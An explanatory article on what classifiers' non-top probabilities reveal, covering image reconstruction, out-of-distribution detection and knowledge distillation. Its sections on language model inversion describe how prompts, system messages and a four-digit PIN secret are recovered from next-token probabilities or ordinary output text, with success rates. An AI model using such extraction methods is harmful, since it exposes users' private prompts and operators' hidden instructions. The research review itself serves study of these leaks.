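When Teterwak and colleagues added the same number to every logit of the robust classifier, the reconstructions changed in contrast and sharpness. Changing the brightness of the original photo also shifted its logits by a common amount. This shift doesn't change the probabilities, so experiments on logits somewhat overstate what the probabilities reveal about brightness.

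Rounding is a bigger problem. When the 1,000 probabilities for the kitten photo are rounded to three decimals, only four are above zero, so a claim about how much an output reveals is incomplete without the precision of the probabilities.

### Prompts from next-token probabilities

A language model is a classifier whose input is the text so far and whose classes are the tokens that could come next. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, were the first to recover the text from these probabilities. They recorded the probabilities that Llama-2 7B, an open model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, gave for the first token after each of 2.33 million prompts. They then trained an inverter with 222 million parameters to reconstruct each prompt from those 32,000 probabilities alone.

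The inverter recovered 27% of new prompts of the same kind exactly. Its BLEU score was 59, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap in word sequences. On the chat version of the model, it recovered 23% exactly, while an inverter trained on text sampled from the model recovered none. On prompts from other sources, exact recovery with the original model dropped to 10.5% for coding tasks and 6.3% for a set of conversations.

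In a small experiment, Morris and colleagues replaced one word near the start of each of 100 Wikipedia passages with a synonym and compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after. The KL divergence, which mostly reflects the likely tokens, can fall to zero as the swapped word gets further from the token being predicted. But many of the bits in the stored probabilities still differed, which suggests that some trace of the old word remained, largely in the unlikely tokens. This doesn't show that anyone could work out which word had caused the difference.

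The inverter recovered some kinds of facts much more reliably than others. In prompts with personal details inserted, it got the country right in 76% to 87% of cases but the last name in under 2%. One prompt asked about John Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, published in 1937. The inverter returned nearly the same question about J. D. Salinger's *The Catcher in the Rye*, published in 1951. Salinger's novel did come out in 1951, so the inverter must have taken the year from what it had learned about novels.

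Why can prompts come back exactly when photographs don't? Part of the answer is size. A prompt of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes at most about 960 bits, and the model's output has room for far more than that. A 64 × 64 colour picture takes about 98,000 bits uncompressed, while 1,000 logits at 32 bits each hold 32,000. (Photographs compress well, so this is only a rough comparison.)

### How recovery changes when fewer probabilities are visible

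Many services show only the few highest probabilities, or none. In a smaller version of their experiment, with prompts of up to 16 tokens, Morris and colleagues tested how this limit affects recovery of the prompt. They trained a new inverter for each number of visible probabilities, a control that the apple test lacked.

| Highest probabilities visible | BLEU | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 17.3 |
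| 10 | 4.6 | 17.3 |
| 100 | 8.0 | 21.5 |
| 1,000 | 21.4 | 39.2 |
| 10,000 | 30.7 | 52.0 |
| 32,000 (all) | 38.5 | 60.1 |

(Token F1 combines the share of the prompt's tokens that the inverter found with the share of its own tokens that were right.)

An inverter scores 4.6 whether it is given one probability or ten, so 4.6 is probably about what it would get by guessing a typical prompt. The 1,000 most probable tokens hold 98% of the total probability on average, but adding the remaining 2% nearly doubles the score, which is strong evidence that improbable tokens can be useful to an inverter.

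When Morris and colleagues deleted parts of the output without retraining the inverter, likely tokens mattered more than unlikely ones. The least likely tokens were only slightly more useful than the same number chosen at random. Unlikely tokens are important collectively because there are so many of them.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) showed in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* that most of a language model's next-token probabilities are redundant. Differences between logits depend linearly on the model's D final features, so D + 1 suitably chosen probabilities are enough to determine those features, and therefore all the other probabilities. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, roughly 4,600 of the 100,277 probabilities are enough.

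One test gave the inverter only the probabilities of a random set of tokens, 100 more than the number of features. With one generation step of Llama 2, exact recovery was 27.0%, against 26.6% from the complete list. So the inverter needs enough different values, but they don't have to come from the improbable tokens.

These models have at most a few thousand features, so the top 10,000 probabilities already determine the other 22,000 if the numbers are exact. The drop from 38.5 to 30.7 in the table above must therefore come from rounding or from the inverter not using all the information in the probabilities it was given. Even a retrained decoder gives only a lower limit on the information in its input.

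The saving in space let Nazir and colleagues use the probabilities from many steps of the model's answer instead of only the first. For Llama 2 Chat:

| Prompts | Exact recovery, 1 step | Exact recovery, 64 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 24.3% | 51.1% |
| Coding tasks | 3.2% | 60.5% |
| Conversations | 1.5% | 13.0% |

Some of this gain comes from the words the model writes, rather than the scores of tokens it didn't choose. Models tend to repeat or paraphrase the prompt in their answers, so later steps can reveal its words directly. In one example, the word "afraid" in the prompt became recoverable when the model wrote "fear". An earlier inverter that used only text recovered 21.1% of the first kind of prompt and 16.9% of the coding tasks, so the probabilities seem to add a lot, although the two inverters differ in other ways.

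The method worked less well on Llama 3 Instruct, where 32 steps gave 32.6% on the first kind of prompt. It also did poorly on system messages, the hidden instructions a company puts before a user's text. Its token F1 on system messages was 34 to 38, compared with 89 on ordinary prompts.

### Is every prompt recoverable in principle?

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never lead to exactly the same features at the last token. For any two prompts, the distance between their features is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly small set of weights. The distance isn't zero everywhere, because at least one choice of weights gives the two prompts different features. Random starting weights therefore have probability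 zero of being in the set where the features match, and the researchers proved that gradient descent doesn't move the weights into that set. They also made about five billion comparisons between 100,000 prompts and found no two with the same features.

The full list of probabilities normally determines those features, so if the numbers are exact, it should also identify the prompt, in the sense that no other prompt gives the same numbers. Finding that prompt is a separate problem. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens perfectly from GPT-2 Small, but they used the features at every position in the text, which let them test one token at a time. They left recovery from the last position alone to future work. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also started from GPT-2's internal features, and recovered between 66.9% and 97.5% of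 10-token prompts exactly, depending on how many candidates they considered. Neither result shows how much an ordinary user could recover from the probabilities.

The theorem assumes exact numbers, so it may not hold after coarse rounding. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports no collisions between prompts when the features were rounded to 8 bits, but some at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. The pairs of prompts that were hardest to tell apart also got closer together as the texts got longer. Nikolaou and colleagues had found no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights, which changes the model without making its output coarser.

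For Morris and colleagues, 16-bit numbers were nearly enough. Using 32 bits raised the BLEU score only from 38.5 to 39.7.

### Recovery from text without any scores

The probabilities also affect which words a model writes, so ordinary text carries some of the same information. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained an inverter on reversed text from the target model to predict the previous token instead of the next one. The inverter needs only one response and no probabilities. Their aim was slightly different because they also counted a prompt as a success if it would produce a similar response, even if the user hadn't written it.

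*LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) gives a cleaner example, because the model wrote lists on subjects unrelated to the secret, a four-digit PIN in its prompt. One list revealed almost nothing, but the researchers combined the small shifts in probability over about 20 lists. They identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly, each from 10,000 possibilities, and had the right PIN among their top ten guesses for 42 of the 50.

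How much leaks this way depends heavily on the model and the request. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) covers eight models. Under the most revealing prompts, a one-digit secret could be recovered every time from the output of six of them. For secrets of four digits or more, guesses based on the text from Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano were never better than chance. Requests for lists of numbers caused most of the leakage, and open-ended requests caused almost none.

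## How can a person read the wrong-class scores of a single prediction?

Someone reading a single prediction usually has only a list of scores and no decoder. The useful clue is a class, other than the predicted one, that scored higher than it normally does for similar images. The scores alone rarely show why, so the reader also has to change the image and see which scores change.

### Four reasons for a high runner-up

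A rejected class can score high because the photograph contains a second object. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, but many show objects from several of its classes. A network that recognises two objects has to split the probability between them.

The picture may instead contain a feature that two classes share, such as headlights that resemble a cat's eyes. *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions* (Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues, 2017) describes a likely case, in which the classifier GoogLeNet gave a photo of a cockatoo its highest score for "cockatoo" and its second highest for "white wolf". The bird's face supported "cockatoo", but parts of its body counted against that class, probably because they supported "white wolf".

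A second object in a photo can produce the same output as a feature shared by two classes. In the three-feature network from earlier, a car with bright headlights and a car with fur on its seats got the same three probabilities. If the fur belongs to a cat, only the second photo contains one, so the probabilities alone can't show whether a cat is present.

A network may also have learned to associate a background with a class. Zintgraf and colleagues found that AlexNet seemed to rely on the sky to recognise a balloon more than two newer networks did. The sky is also probably why birds and airplanes appear similar in the class averages of Adelöw and colleagues. These findings are evidence that backgrounds affect scores in general, but they don't prove that the background caused any particular runner-up.

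Finally, people may find the image ambiguous too. Researchers have measured this for every test image in CIFAR-10.

### CIFAR-10H: what people see in the same images

For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) asked 2,571 people to sort the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 into its ten classes. Each person sorted 200 images. After removing 14 people who failed attention checks, they had 511,400 answers, or about 51 per image. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, gives each image a soft label, which records the share of people who chose each class.

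People agree about most of these images. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) used CIFAR-10H to compute a score for each image that is low when people clearly favour the original label. The score was below 0.1 for more than 80% of the images, and it tended to be higher for images that networks misclassified. Disagreement among people therefore helps to explain a network's mistakes, but it can't explain which wrong classes score highest on the many images that people find easy.

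When people do disagree, their second choice depends on the image as well as its class. Peterson and colleagues fine-tuned some networks on each image's own human soft label and others on the average soft label for its class. On new images, the networks trained on individual labels matched people's answers better. This is good evidence that images of the same class differ in which other classes they resemble, and that a network can learn these differences.

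Networks trained on hard labels matched people less well. Even the combined predictions of eight such networks had a cross-entropy of 0.41 against the human labels, and each network alone did worse. Fine-tuning on the human labels lowered the cross-entropy of most of the networks to about 0.3. Some of that improvement may only reflect lower confidence, since cross-entropy penalizes an overconfident network even when it ranks the classes as people do. Comparing the network's second choice with people's is a better test of ranking, and training on human labels improved that match by about 5% on average.

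CIFAR-10H has 51 answers per image, so the smallest nonzero share a class can receive is about 2%. That is too coarse to test the differences between probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ that Hinton's group described.

### A reading procedure

Suppose a network gives a photo a probability of 0.970 for car, and the rest goes to four other classes. The numbers are invented.

| | truck | cat | ship | frog |
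|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.0009 | 0.0001 |
| Log-ratio to car | −3.66 | −5.49 | −6.98 | −9.18 |
| Average log-ratio for car photos | −3.50 | −8.50 | −6.50 | −9.00 |
| Deviation | −0.16 | +3.01 | −0.48 | −0.18 |

1. Take the natural logarithm of each rejected class's probability divided by the top class's. This gives the difference between their logits (at T = 1), and puts large and tiny probabilities on the same scale.
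2. Subtract the average of the same log-ratio over other photos of cars. This is the split into class-average profile and instance deviation, applied to logarithms.
3. Look at the largest deviations. Truck is the runner-up here, but it nearly always is for a car. Cat is the unusual score, because relative to car it is e^3.01, or about 20, times its typical level.
4. Change the part of the image that might be responsible and compute the scores again.

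The averages in the second step should come from images the network wasn't trained on, because training tends to reduce the differences between its scores for the training images. It also helps to divide each deviation by the usual spread for that class. Even then, if the deviations follow a bell curve, a network with 999 rejected classes will give one or two of them a deviation above three standard deviations for an ordinary photo. If every deviation is positive, the score for car has probably fallen, and the rejected classes don't need separate explanations.

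For the last step, Zintgraf and colleagues developed a systematic method, building on earlier work by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko. It replaces a small patch of the image with plausible alternatives, sampled to fit the surrounding pixels, and averages the network's predictions over ten samples. The patch's effect on class c is its weight of evidence:

WE = log₂ odds(c | image) − log₂ odds(c | image without the patch)

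Here the odds are p/(1 − p). A positive value means the patch supports the class, and a negative value means it counts against the class. The method slides the patch across the whole image to map the evidence for any class, including one the classifier rejected.

This formula can separate the two cars that had the same output. In the three-feature network, we can remove a feature by setting it to zero:

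| Feature removed | car | cat | bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlights, from the car seen from the front | +4.3 | +1.0 | −8.7 |
| Fur, from the car with fur on its seats | −3.4 | +4.3 | −0.1 |

The headlights are evidence for both car and cat, as we would expect if the two classes share a feature. The fur is evidence for cat but against car, which is what we would expect if the image contained a second object. To test for a background effect, we can replace the background but keep the object. An ambiguous image may have no single patch that explains the runner-up's score, in which case asking a few people what the image shows is a better test.

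The log-ratio between car and cat would not have shown the role of the headlights. Removing them lowers both logits by 6, car's from 9 to 3 and cat's from 6 to 0, so the ratio stays the same. But cat's ratio to bicycle changes from 20:1 to 1:20. A reader who changes an image should therefore compare the suspicious class with several others, not only with the top class.

The method was slow, taking 20 to 70 minutes per image on the hardware of the time, depending on the network. It also adds a small correction to every probability to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. With ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, this correction hides most probability changes smaller than about one in a million. The replaced patches may also be unrealistic inputs for the network, although sampling them from their surroundings reduces this risk.

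### Why logits and probabilities give different explanations

Zintgraf and colleagues also compared maps for logits with maps for probabilities. In a photo of an elephant, AlexNet's top three classes were all kinds of elephant. The three logit maps looked much alike because the same parts of the animal support all three classes. The probability maps differed, and the ears were the crucial difference between the kinds.

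Softmax produces this effect because each probability depends on every logit. If a small change in a pixel x changes the logits zⱼ, then the probability of class c changes at the rate

∂p_c/∂x = p_c (∂z_c/∂x − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂zⱼ/∂x)

The bracket compares the effect on class c with the average effect on all classes. A feature that raises every logit by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities, however large the amount. A map of the "African elephant" logit therefore shows all the features that support that class, while a map of its probability shows those that favour it over the other classes.

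*Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two trained networks can have identical probabilities but very different logit gradients, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even if that amount varies with the input. An explanation of a single logit may therefore depend on an accident of training. Log-ratios of the probabilities avoid this problem because the shared amount cancels, and they still work when the probabilities are so small that changes in them aren't visible.

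A reader can also use the second-ranked class to understand why an unexpected part of the image matters for the top-ranked class. In a balloon photo, the VGG network relied heavily on the basket, and its second choice was parachute. Balloons and parachutes have similar canopies, but only the balloon has a basket.

### From class scores to attributes and unseen classes

If a photo scores high for several animals with stripes, it probably shows stripes. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning To Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, turned this idea into a method called indirect attribute prediction. It starts from a table of which classes have which attributes, and computes

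P(attribute | image) = Σₖ P(attribute | class k) × P(class k | image)

The first factor is 1 if class k has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, so the formula adds up the probabilities of the classes that have the attribute. Suppose a classifier gives an unfamiliar animal 0.4 for tiger, 0.3 for lion, 0.2 for bobcat and 0.1 for horse. The formula then gives "claws" a probability of 0.9 and "stripes" 0.4. To recognise a class with no training images, the method divides the probability of each of that class's attributes by how common the attribute is, multiplies the results, and picks the class with the highest product. Lampert and colleagues collected a dataset for testing this kind of recognition, Animals with Attributes, with over 30,000 images of 50 kinds of animal and a table of 85 attributes.

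The formula counts a high score for a class as evidence for all of that class's attributes. This fails when the runner-up shares only one feature with the image. For the car seen from the front, "fur" gets the same probability as cat, 0.047, compared with 0.002 for the car seen from the side, yet neither car has fur. In the 2009 experiments, training a separate classifier for each attribute directly on the images worked much better.

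*Zero-Shot Learning by Convex Combination of Semantic Embeddings* (2013) replaces the table of attributes with word embeddings, lists of numbers that put words with related meanings close together. Its method, ConSE, takes the network's T most probable classes, averages their embeddings weighted by their probabilities, and returns the unseen class whose embedding is nearest to that average. If an image gets 0.6 for lion and 0.4 for tiger, the average is 0.6 × lion + 0.4 × tiger, a point between the two. With T = 1, ConSE uses only the most probable class and ignores the rest.

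ConSE needs no training beyond the original classifier. According to the textbook *Representation Learning for Natural Language Processing* (2021), it recognised unseen classes better than DeViSE, an earlier method that trains a network to predict embeddings, but did worse on classes seen in training. Its success on unseen classes is evidence that the runners-up carry usable information about what an object resembles. But ConSE can't distinguish the causes of a mixed score. It could map a photo of a lion next to a tiger and a photo of a cross between them to the same point.

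### DarkSight: a map of whole outputs

A single output is easier to read alongside similar ones. *Interpreting Deep Classifiers by Visual Distillation of Dark Knowledge* (Xu, Park and colleagues, 2018) describes DarkSight, a tool that plots each image as a point on a flat map, placing images with similar outputs close together.

The method trains a very simple student classifier to reproduce the original network's full list of probabilities from only an image's two map coordinates. Training adjusts both the student and the coordinates. The loss is the average of the KL divergences in both directions between the student's probabilities and the original network's. Each class forms a cluster on the map, with typical images of the class near its centre.

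The images worth inspecting are at the edges of the clusters. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, one outlying image scored 0.52 for "5" and 0.44 for "0". Another scored 0.52 for "2" and between 0.08 and 0.16 for each of four other digits. Two 2s misclassified as 7s were neighbours on the map, and both had a long top stroke and no curl at the bottom. For CIFAR-10, the map showed a curve of images running from the airplane cluster to the bird cluster, including 38 that the network did not clearly assign to either class. t-SNE, a standard mapping method, squeezed the same images into a small area where they were easy to miss.

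DarkSight also gives a measure of confidence that depends on which wrong classes score high. An output of 0.95 for cat and 0.03 for dog has the same entropy as one of 0.95 for cat and 0.03 for airplane, if the remaining probabilities match. But the second is stranger, and if few other images have similar outputs, it falls in a sparse part of the map. Xu and colleagues left images in sparse regions unclassified. On CIFAR-10, this picked out the network's mistakes better than measuring how unusual the full list of ten probabilities was.

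Two coordinates can't preserve all the information in the network's probabilities. On CIFAR-100, the student's top class matched the network's 99.9% of the time, but the student's probabilities diverged from the network's by 0.383 on average, compared with 0.025 on CIFAR-10. The loss also gives little weight to classes that both models assign very low probabilities. The map is therefore better for finding strange predictions than for studying very small scores.

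### How the order of rejected classes can flag unfamiliar inputs

A classifier assigns every input to one of its classes, even an input that belongs to none of them. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution. A network may confidently label one of these inputs "dog", but the label is suspect if wolf and coyote don't have the next-highest scores, as they usually do for dogs.

*RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) builds a detector on this idea. It first trains an ordinary network and counts how often each class takes each rank. In the paper's example, for 100 correctly classified images of class 2, class 1 comes second in 80, class 3 comes third in 75, and class 4 comes last in 80, so the typical order is 2, 1, 3, 4. With more classes, several may be most frequent at the same rank, so an optimiser picks the order with the highest total count.

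A new network then learns to reproduce the typical order for each class as well as the correct label. The extra loss comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which treats a ranking π as a series of choices. The top class competes with all the others, the second with those that remain, and so on:

P(π | z) = Πᵢ exp(z of class πᵢ) / Σ_{j≥i} exp(z of class πⱼ)

The loss is −log P. For the car seen from the front, with logits of 9, 6 and 3 for car, cat and bicycle, the order car–cat–bicycle has a probability of 0.950 × 0.953 = 0.905 and a loss of 0.10. The car seen from the side has the same top score, but bicycle comes second. If the typical order puts cat second, the loss for this photo is 3.10. Training then pushes the network to rank the same class second for both cars, although the difference correctly reflected what each photo showed.

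To score a new input, RankOOD finds the top class, compares the order of the other classes with the typical order, and penalises misplaced classes and unusual logits. The usual measure of a detector is FPR95, the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts when set to accept 95% of familiar ones. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers, using the top probability alone gave an FPR95 of 24.2%. After RankOOD's training, the same method gave about 15.2%, and RankOOD's full score gave 12.2%. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from the training and one quarter from the new score.

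### PL-KD: a separate ranking for each image

In *Mining the Shadows*, Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues (November 2026) addressed RankOOD's loss of differences between individual images. They noted that RankOOD resembles self-distillation, but uses one target per class instead of one per image, and uses the order of the classes without their probabilities. Averaging a target over a class makes it less noisy but suppresses whatever is particular to an image.

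Their new loss, PL-KD, uses the teacher's probabilities for each image and applies them rank by rank:

1. Draw a ranking at random, using the teacher's probabilities in the Plackett–Luce model.
2. Compute the cross-entropy between the teacher's probabilities and the student's.
3. Remove the first class in the ranking, rescale both sets of probabilities to sum to 1, and compute the cross-entropy again.
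4. Continue down the ranking and add up the results.

The rescaling increases the effect of small probabilities on the loss. In Hinton's dog example, swapping cow (10⁻⁶) and car (10⁻⁹) added only 0.000007 to the ordinary cross-entropy. Once dog and cat are removed from the ranking, cow has a probability of 0.999 and car 0.001, so the same swap adds about 6.9. Swapping two classes with almost equal teacher probabilities adds very little to the loss, whereas a loss based only on order does not reduce the penalty when the probabilities are close.

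One test photo from ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, shows the difference between class targets and image targets. The teacher assigned the photo probabilities of 0.43 for Afghan hound, 0.30 for German shepherd and 0.07 for llama. The student trained with PL-KD kept the first two classes in the same order and moved golden retriever just above llama. RankOOD classified the dog as a Yorkshire terrier with a probability of only 0.13, and rejected the photo as unfamiliar.

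### The theory behind the ranking signal

*Mining the Shadows* also gives a mathematical reason why the wrong-class scores of unfamiliar inputs should have a different order. It models the features of a familiar image as a sum of background features, local features of its own class, global features shared with related classes, and noise. In this model, an unfamiliar input has noise and a weaker version of one class's local features, but none of the shared global features.

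For a linear classifier trained with squared error, the average score of a rejected class rises with its similarity to the true class. For unfamiliar inputs the order is reversed, and more similar classes score lower. Features shared by wolves and dogs raise the dog score on every wolf photo, so training compensates by giving features found only in wolves a negative weight for "dog". When an unfamiliar input has wolf-like local features but lacks the shared ones, the negative weight lowers its dog score without the shared features to offset it. The effect can be small compared with the noise, but self-distillation strengthens it.

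This account explains clearly how the signal could arise, but it assumes much of what it is meant to explain. It takes as a premise that unfamiliar inputs lack the shared features, yet a coyote shown to a network trained only on wolves and dogs would surely have many of them. In addition, the proof covers ordinary self-distillation but not PL-KD.

### Detection and accuracy

The table gives the results from *Mining the Shadows* for ResNet-18 networks, in per cent. Near inputs are photographs of other classes. Far inputs differ more, such as textures or, for the CIFAR networks, handwritten digits. The detector is LogitGap, which subtracts the average of all the other logits from the largest. (Despite the name, this is not the gap between the top two logits.)

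| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | FPR95, near | FPR95, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Hard labels | 95.1 | 61.3 | 41.7 |
| | RankOOD | 94.1 | 36.4 | 23.6 |
| | Self-distillation | 94.9 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| | PL-KD | 94.7 | 30.1 | 19.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Hard labels | 77.3 | 54.7 | 55.2 |
| | RankOOD | 72.3 | 59.5 | 58.2 |
| | Self-distillation | 77.5 | 54.5 | 53.8 |
| | PL-KD | 77.6 | 53.1 | 53.0 |
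| ImageNet-200 | Hard labels | 86.4 | 54.8 | 32.9 |
| | RankOOD | 84.7 | 54.2 | 31.3 |
| | Self-distillation | 86.6 | 54.2 | 28.7 |
| | PL-KD | 87.5 | 51.6 | 29.1 |

(The paper also prints 77.3 for RankOOD's accuracy on CIFAR-100, but the gain of 5.3 points that it reports for PL-KD matches 72.3.)

The accuracy results favour image-level targets. Giving RankOOD a separate ranking for each image, with no other change to its loss, raised accuracy from 72.3% to 77.4% on CIFAR-100 and from 84.7% to 87.3% on ImageNet-200, but lowered it from 94.1% to 93.4% on CIFAR-10.

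The case for PL-KD as a detector is weaker. Ordinary self-distillation achieves nearly all of the improvement on CIFAR-10 and does slightly better than PL-KD on far inputs for ImageNet-200. The comparison also puts RankOOD at a disadvantage, because it was trained for 100 rounds and tested without its own score. In the original RankOOD paper, with 300 to 500 rounds and that score, it reached 52.6% on near inputs and 47.4% on far inputs for CIFAR-100, and 50.1% and 27.7% for ImageNet-200, all better than PL-KD's figures.

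LogitGap also stays the same if the rejected classes swap scores, so these results don't test whether an unfamiliar input has its rejected classes in the wrong order. The theory doesn't explain these results either. It predicts that self-distillation makes the gaps between rejected classes more informative but leaves the gaps between the top class and the rest about as informative as before, and LogitGap averages the second kind of gap. RankOOD's own score is more direct evidence for reading the order, as it lowered the error on house numbers from about 15% to 12%.

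Even the better detectors accept about half of the near inputs on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200. Outlier exposure, which means training on examples of unfamiliar images, helps far more in some cases. With it, the acceptance rate for near inputs on CIFAR-100 was about 30%, and adding PL-KD lowered that rate by less than one percentage point.

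## How does knowledge distillation use the wrong-class probabilities?

Distillation trains a student to match the teacher's probability for every class, so the student's loss also depends on how closely it matches the wrong-class probabilities. In the original method, these probabilities contribute very little to the loss when the teacher is confident. Much of the later work on the loss is meant to give them more weight.

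### Model compression before 2015

In 2006, Bucilă, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil trained small neural networks to imitate large ensembles, using the ensembles' scores on unlabelled data as training targets. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013) reports that the small networks had a thousand times fewer parameters and were often just as accurate.

Ba and Caruana did the same with networks that have a single hidden layer. On TIMIT, a standard set of speech recordings, a network with 8,000 hidden units misclassified 23.1% of speech sounds after training on hard labels. A network of about the same size, trained on the logits of nine convolutional networks, misclassified 21.6%. A network of this size could therefore represent the better solution, but training on hard labels didn't produce it.

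They matched logits because very unlikely classes, such as cow and car in Hinton's dog example, can have almost no effect on a student trained on the probabilities.

### The distillation loss

Hinton and colleagues kept the probabilities but raised the temperature. For each training example, their method works as follows:

1. Divide the teacher's logits by T and apply softmax, which gives the soft label p.
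2. Do the same with the student's logits, at the same temperature, which gives q.
3. Compute the cross-entropy between p and q.
4. Compute the student's ordinary cross-entropy with the hard label, at T = 1.
5. Add the two, with weights.

If t is the correct class and λ the weight of the hard label, the loss is

L = −T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ − λ log q_t(at T = 1)

After training, the student runs at T = 1. (Defensive distillation, a defence against adversarial examples, reuses this recipe.)

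Including the hard label in the loss helps because a small student usually can't match the teacher exactly, and it is better for its errors to be in the direction of the correct answer. Hinton and colleagues got their best results by weighting the hard-label term considerably less than the soft-label term.

The derivative of the soft cross-entropy with respect to one of the student's logits is very simple:

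∂C/∂zᵢ = (qᵢ − pᵢ)/T

Training moves each logit against its gradient, so it raises the logit of any class the student gives too little probability. The 1/T appears because softmax divides the logits by T. At high temperatures, the difference qᵢ − pᵢ also shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/T, since both outputs approach the same uniform distribution. The gradient therefore shrinks as 1/T², and multiplying the soft term by T² keeps its balance with the hard term about the same when T changes.

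### One training step with three classes

The teacher is now the three-feature network, which gave the car seen from the front logits of 9, 6 and 3 for car, cat and bicycle. Suppose a student gives the same car logits of 6, 3 and 3. It classifies the car correctly but scores cat no higher than bicycle, even though the headlights look like a cat's eyes. The table shows how far one step would move each of the student's logits if we could change them directly, with a step size of 1. The soft-label rows include the T² factor.

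| Label | car | cat | bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | +0.091 | −0.045 | −0.045 |
| Soft, T = 1 | +0.041 | +0.002 | −0.043 |
| Soft, T = 3 | +0.267 | +0.098 | −0.366 |
| Soft, T = 20 | +0.339 | +0.292 | −0.630 |

Training on the hard label lowers the logits for "cat" and "bicycle" by the same amount, so they stay tied, whereas training on any of the three soft labels separates them. A real network can change its logits only by changing its weights. To raise the "cat" logit for this car but not for one seen from the side, it has to respond to the round lights.

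At T = 1 the cat logit hardly moves, because the student's probability for cat (0.045) is already close to the teacher's (0.047). At T = 20 the cat logit rises almost as much as the car logit.

### Why a high temperature amounts to matching logits

When x is small, eˣ is close to 1 + x. If T is large compared with the logits, then for N classes

qᵢ ≈ (1 + zᵢ/T) / (N + Σⱼ zⱼ/T)

Softmax ignores any constant added to all the logits, so we can shift the student's logits z and the teacher's logits v until each set averages zero. The sum in the denominator then disappears, leaving qᵢ ≈ (1 + zᵢ/T)/N and pᵢ ≈ (1 + vᵢ/T)/N. The gradient becomes

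∂C/∂zᵢ ≈ (zᵢ − vᵢ)/(NT²)

This is the gradient of the squared difference ½(zᵢ − vᵢ)², apart from a constant factor. In the example, the shifted logits are 3, 0 and −3 for the teacher and 2, −1 and −1 for the student. The differences are 1, 1 and −2. Dividing them by 3 gives 0.333, 0.333 and −0.667, close to the row for T = 20.

Matching logits directly is therefore a limiting case of distillation, except that the student must also reproduce the constant added to every logit. Ba and Caruana, who trained students this way, argued that a teacher with logits of −10, 0 and 10 has treated an input very differently from one with 10, 20 and 30, although the probabilities are identical. They found that matching logits worked better than minimising KL divergence, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constant.

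In the high-temperature limit, distillation gives the teacher's very negative logits as much weight as any others, but at lower temperatures it gives them much less. Hinton and colleagues noted that ignoring these logits might help, because training on hard labels hardly constrains them and they may be mostly noise, but that it might also lose useful knowledge. Researchers still disagree about whether these logits are useful.

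### Handwritten digits and speech

Hinton and colleagues first tested distillation on MNIST. A network with two hidden layers of 800 units, trained on hard labels without regularisation, made 146 errors on the 10,000 test digits. The teacher, which had 1,200 units per layer and was trained with dropout on images shifted by up to two pixels, made 67 errors. When the small network was also trained to match the teacher's soft labels at T = 20, it made 74.

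The student never saw a shifted image, so it seems to have learned something about shifts from the soft labels alone. Another student learned to recognise a digit that was missing from its training images. However, the 146-error network is a weak baseline, because some other form of regularisation would presumably have removed part of those errors too.

The best temperature depended on the size of the student. With 300 or more units per layer, every temperature above 8 gave similar results, but with only 30, temperatures between 2.5 and 4 worked best. Hinton and colleagues took this as strong evidence that a student too small to learn everything can benefit from ignoring the very negative logits.

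The speech experiment used an 85-million-parameter network from a slightly outdated version of Android's voice search. It assigned each short frame of sound to one of 14,000 classes. The full training set was about 2,000 hours of spoken English, or 700 million examples.

| Training | Frames correct in training | Frames correct in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels, all the data | 63.4% | 58.9% |
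| Hard labels, 3% of the data | 67.3% | 44.5% |
| Soft labels, 3% of the data | 65.4% | 57.0% |

With hard labels, the researchers had to stop training early on the small set because test accuracy began to fall sharply. With soft labels, accuracy settled at 57.0%, recovering 87% of the accuracy lost by training on less data. The teacher had learned from the full set, so the student benefited indirectly from the other 97%, but only through the teacher's labels on about 20 million examples.

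In a second speech experiment, ten such networks together classified 61.1% of frames correctly, and a single student the same size as one of them reached 60.8%.

### Splitting the loss into two parts

*Decoupled Knowledge Distillation*, by Zhao and colleagues, shows exactly how little a confident teacher's wrong-class probabilities influence this loss. The paper separates the true class t from the rest, so "wrong" here means any class other than t.

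Let p̂ᵢ = pᵢ/(1 − p_t) be the teacher's probability for wrong class i after rescaling the wrong classes to sum to 1, and define q̂ᵢ in the same way for the student. For every wrong class,

log(pᵢ/qᵢ) = log(p̂ᵢ/q̂ᵢ) + log((1 − p_t)/(1 − q_t))

The last term is the same for all wrong classes, so it comes out of the sum. The KL divergence then splits into

KL(p‖q) = [p_t log(p_t/q_t) + (1 − p_t) log((1 − p_t)/(1 − q_t))] + (1 − p_t) Σ_{i≠t} p̂ᵢ log(p̂ᵢ/q̂ᵢ)

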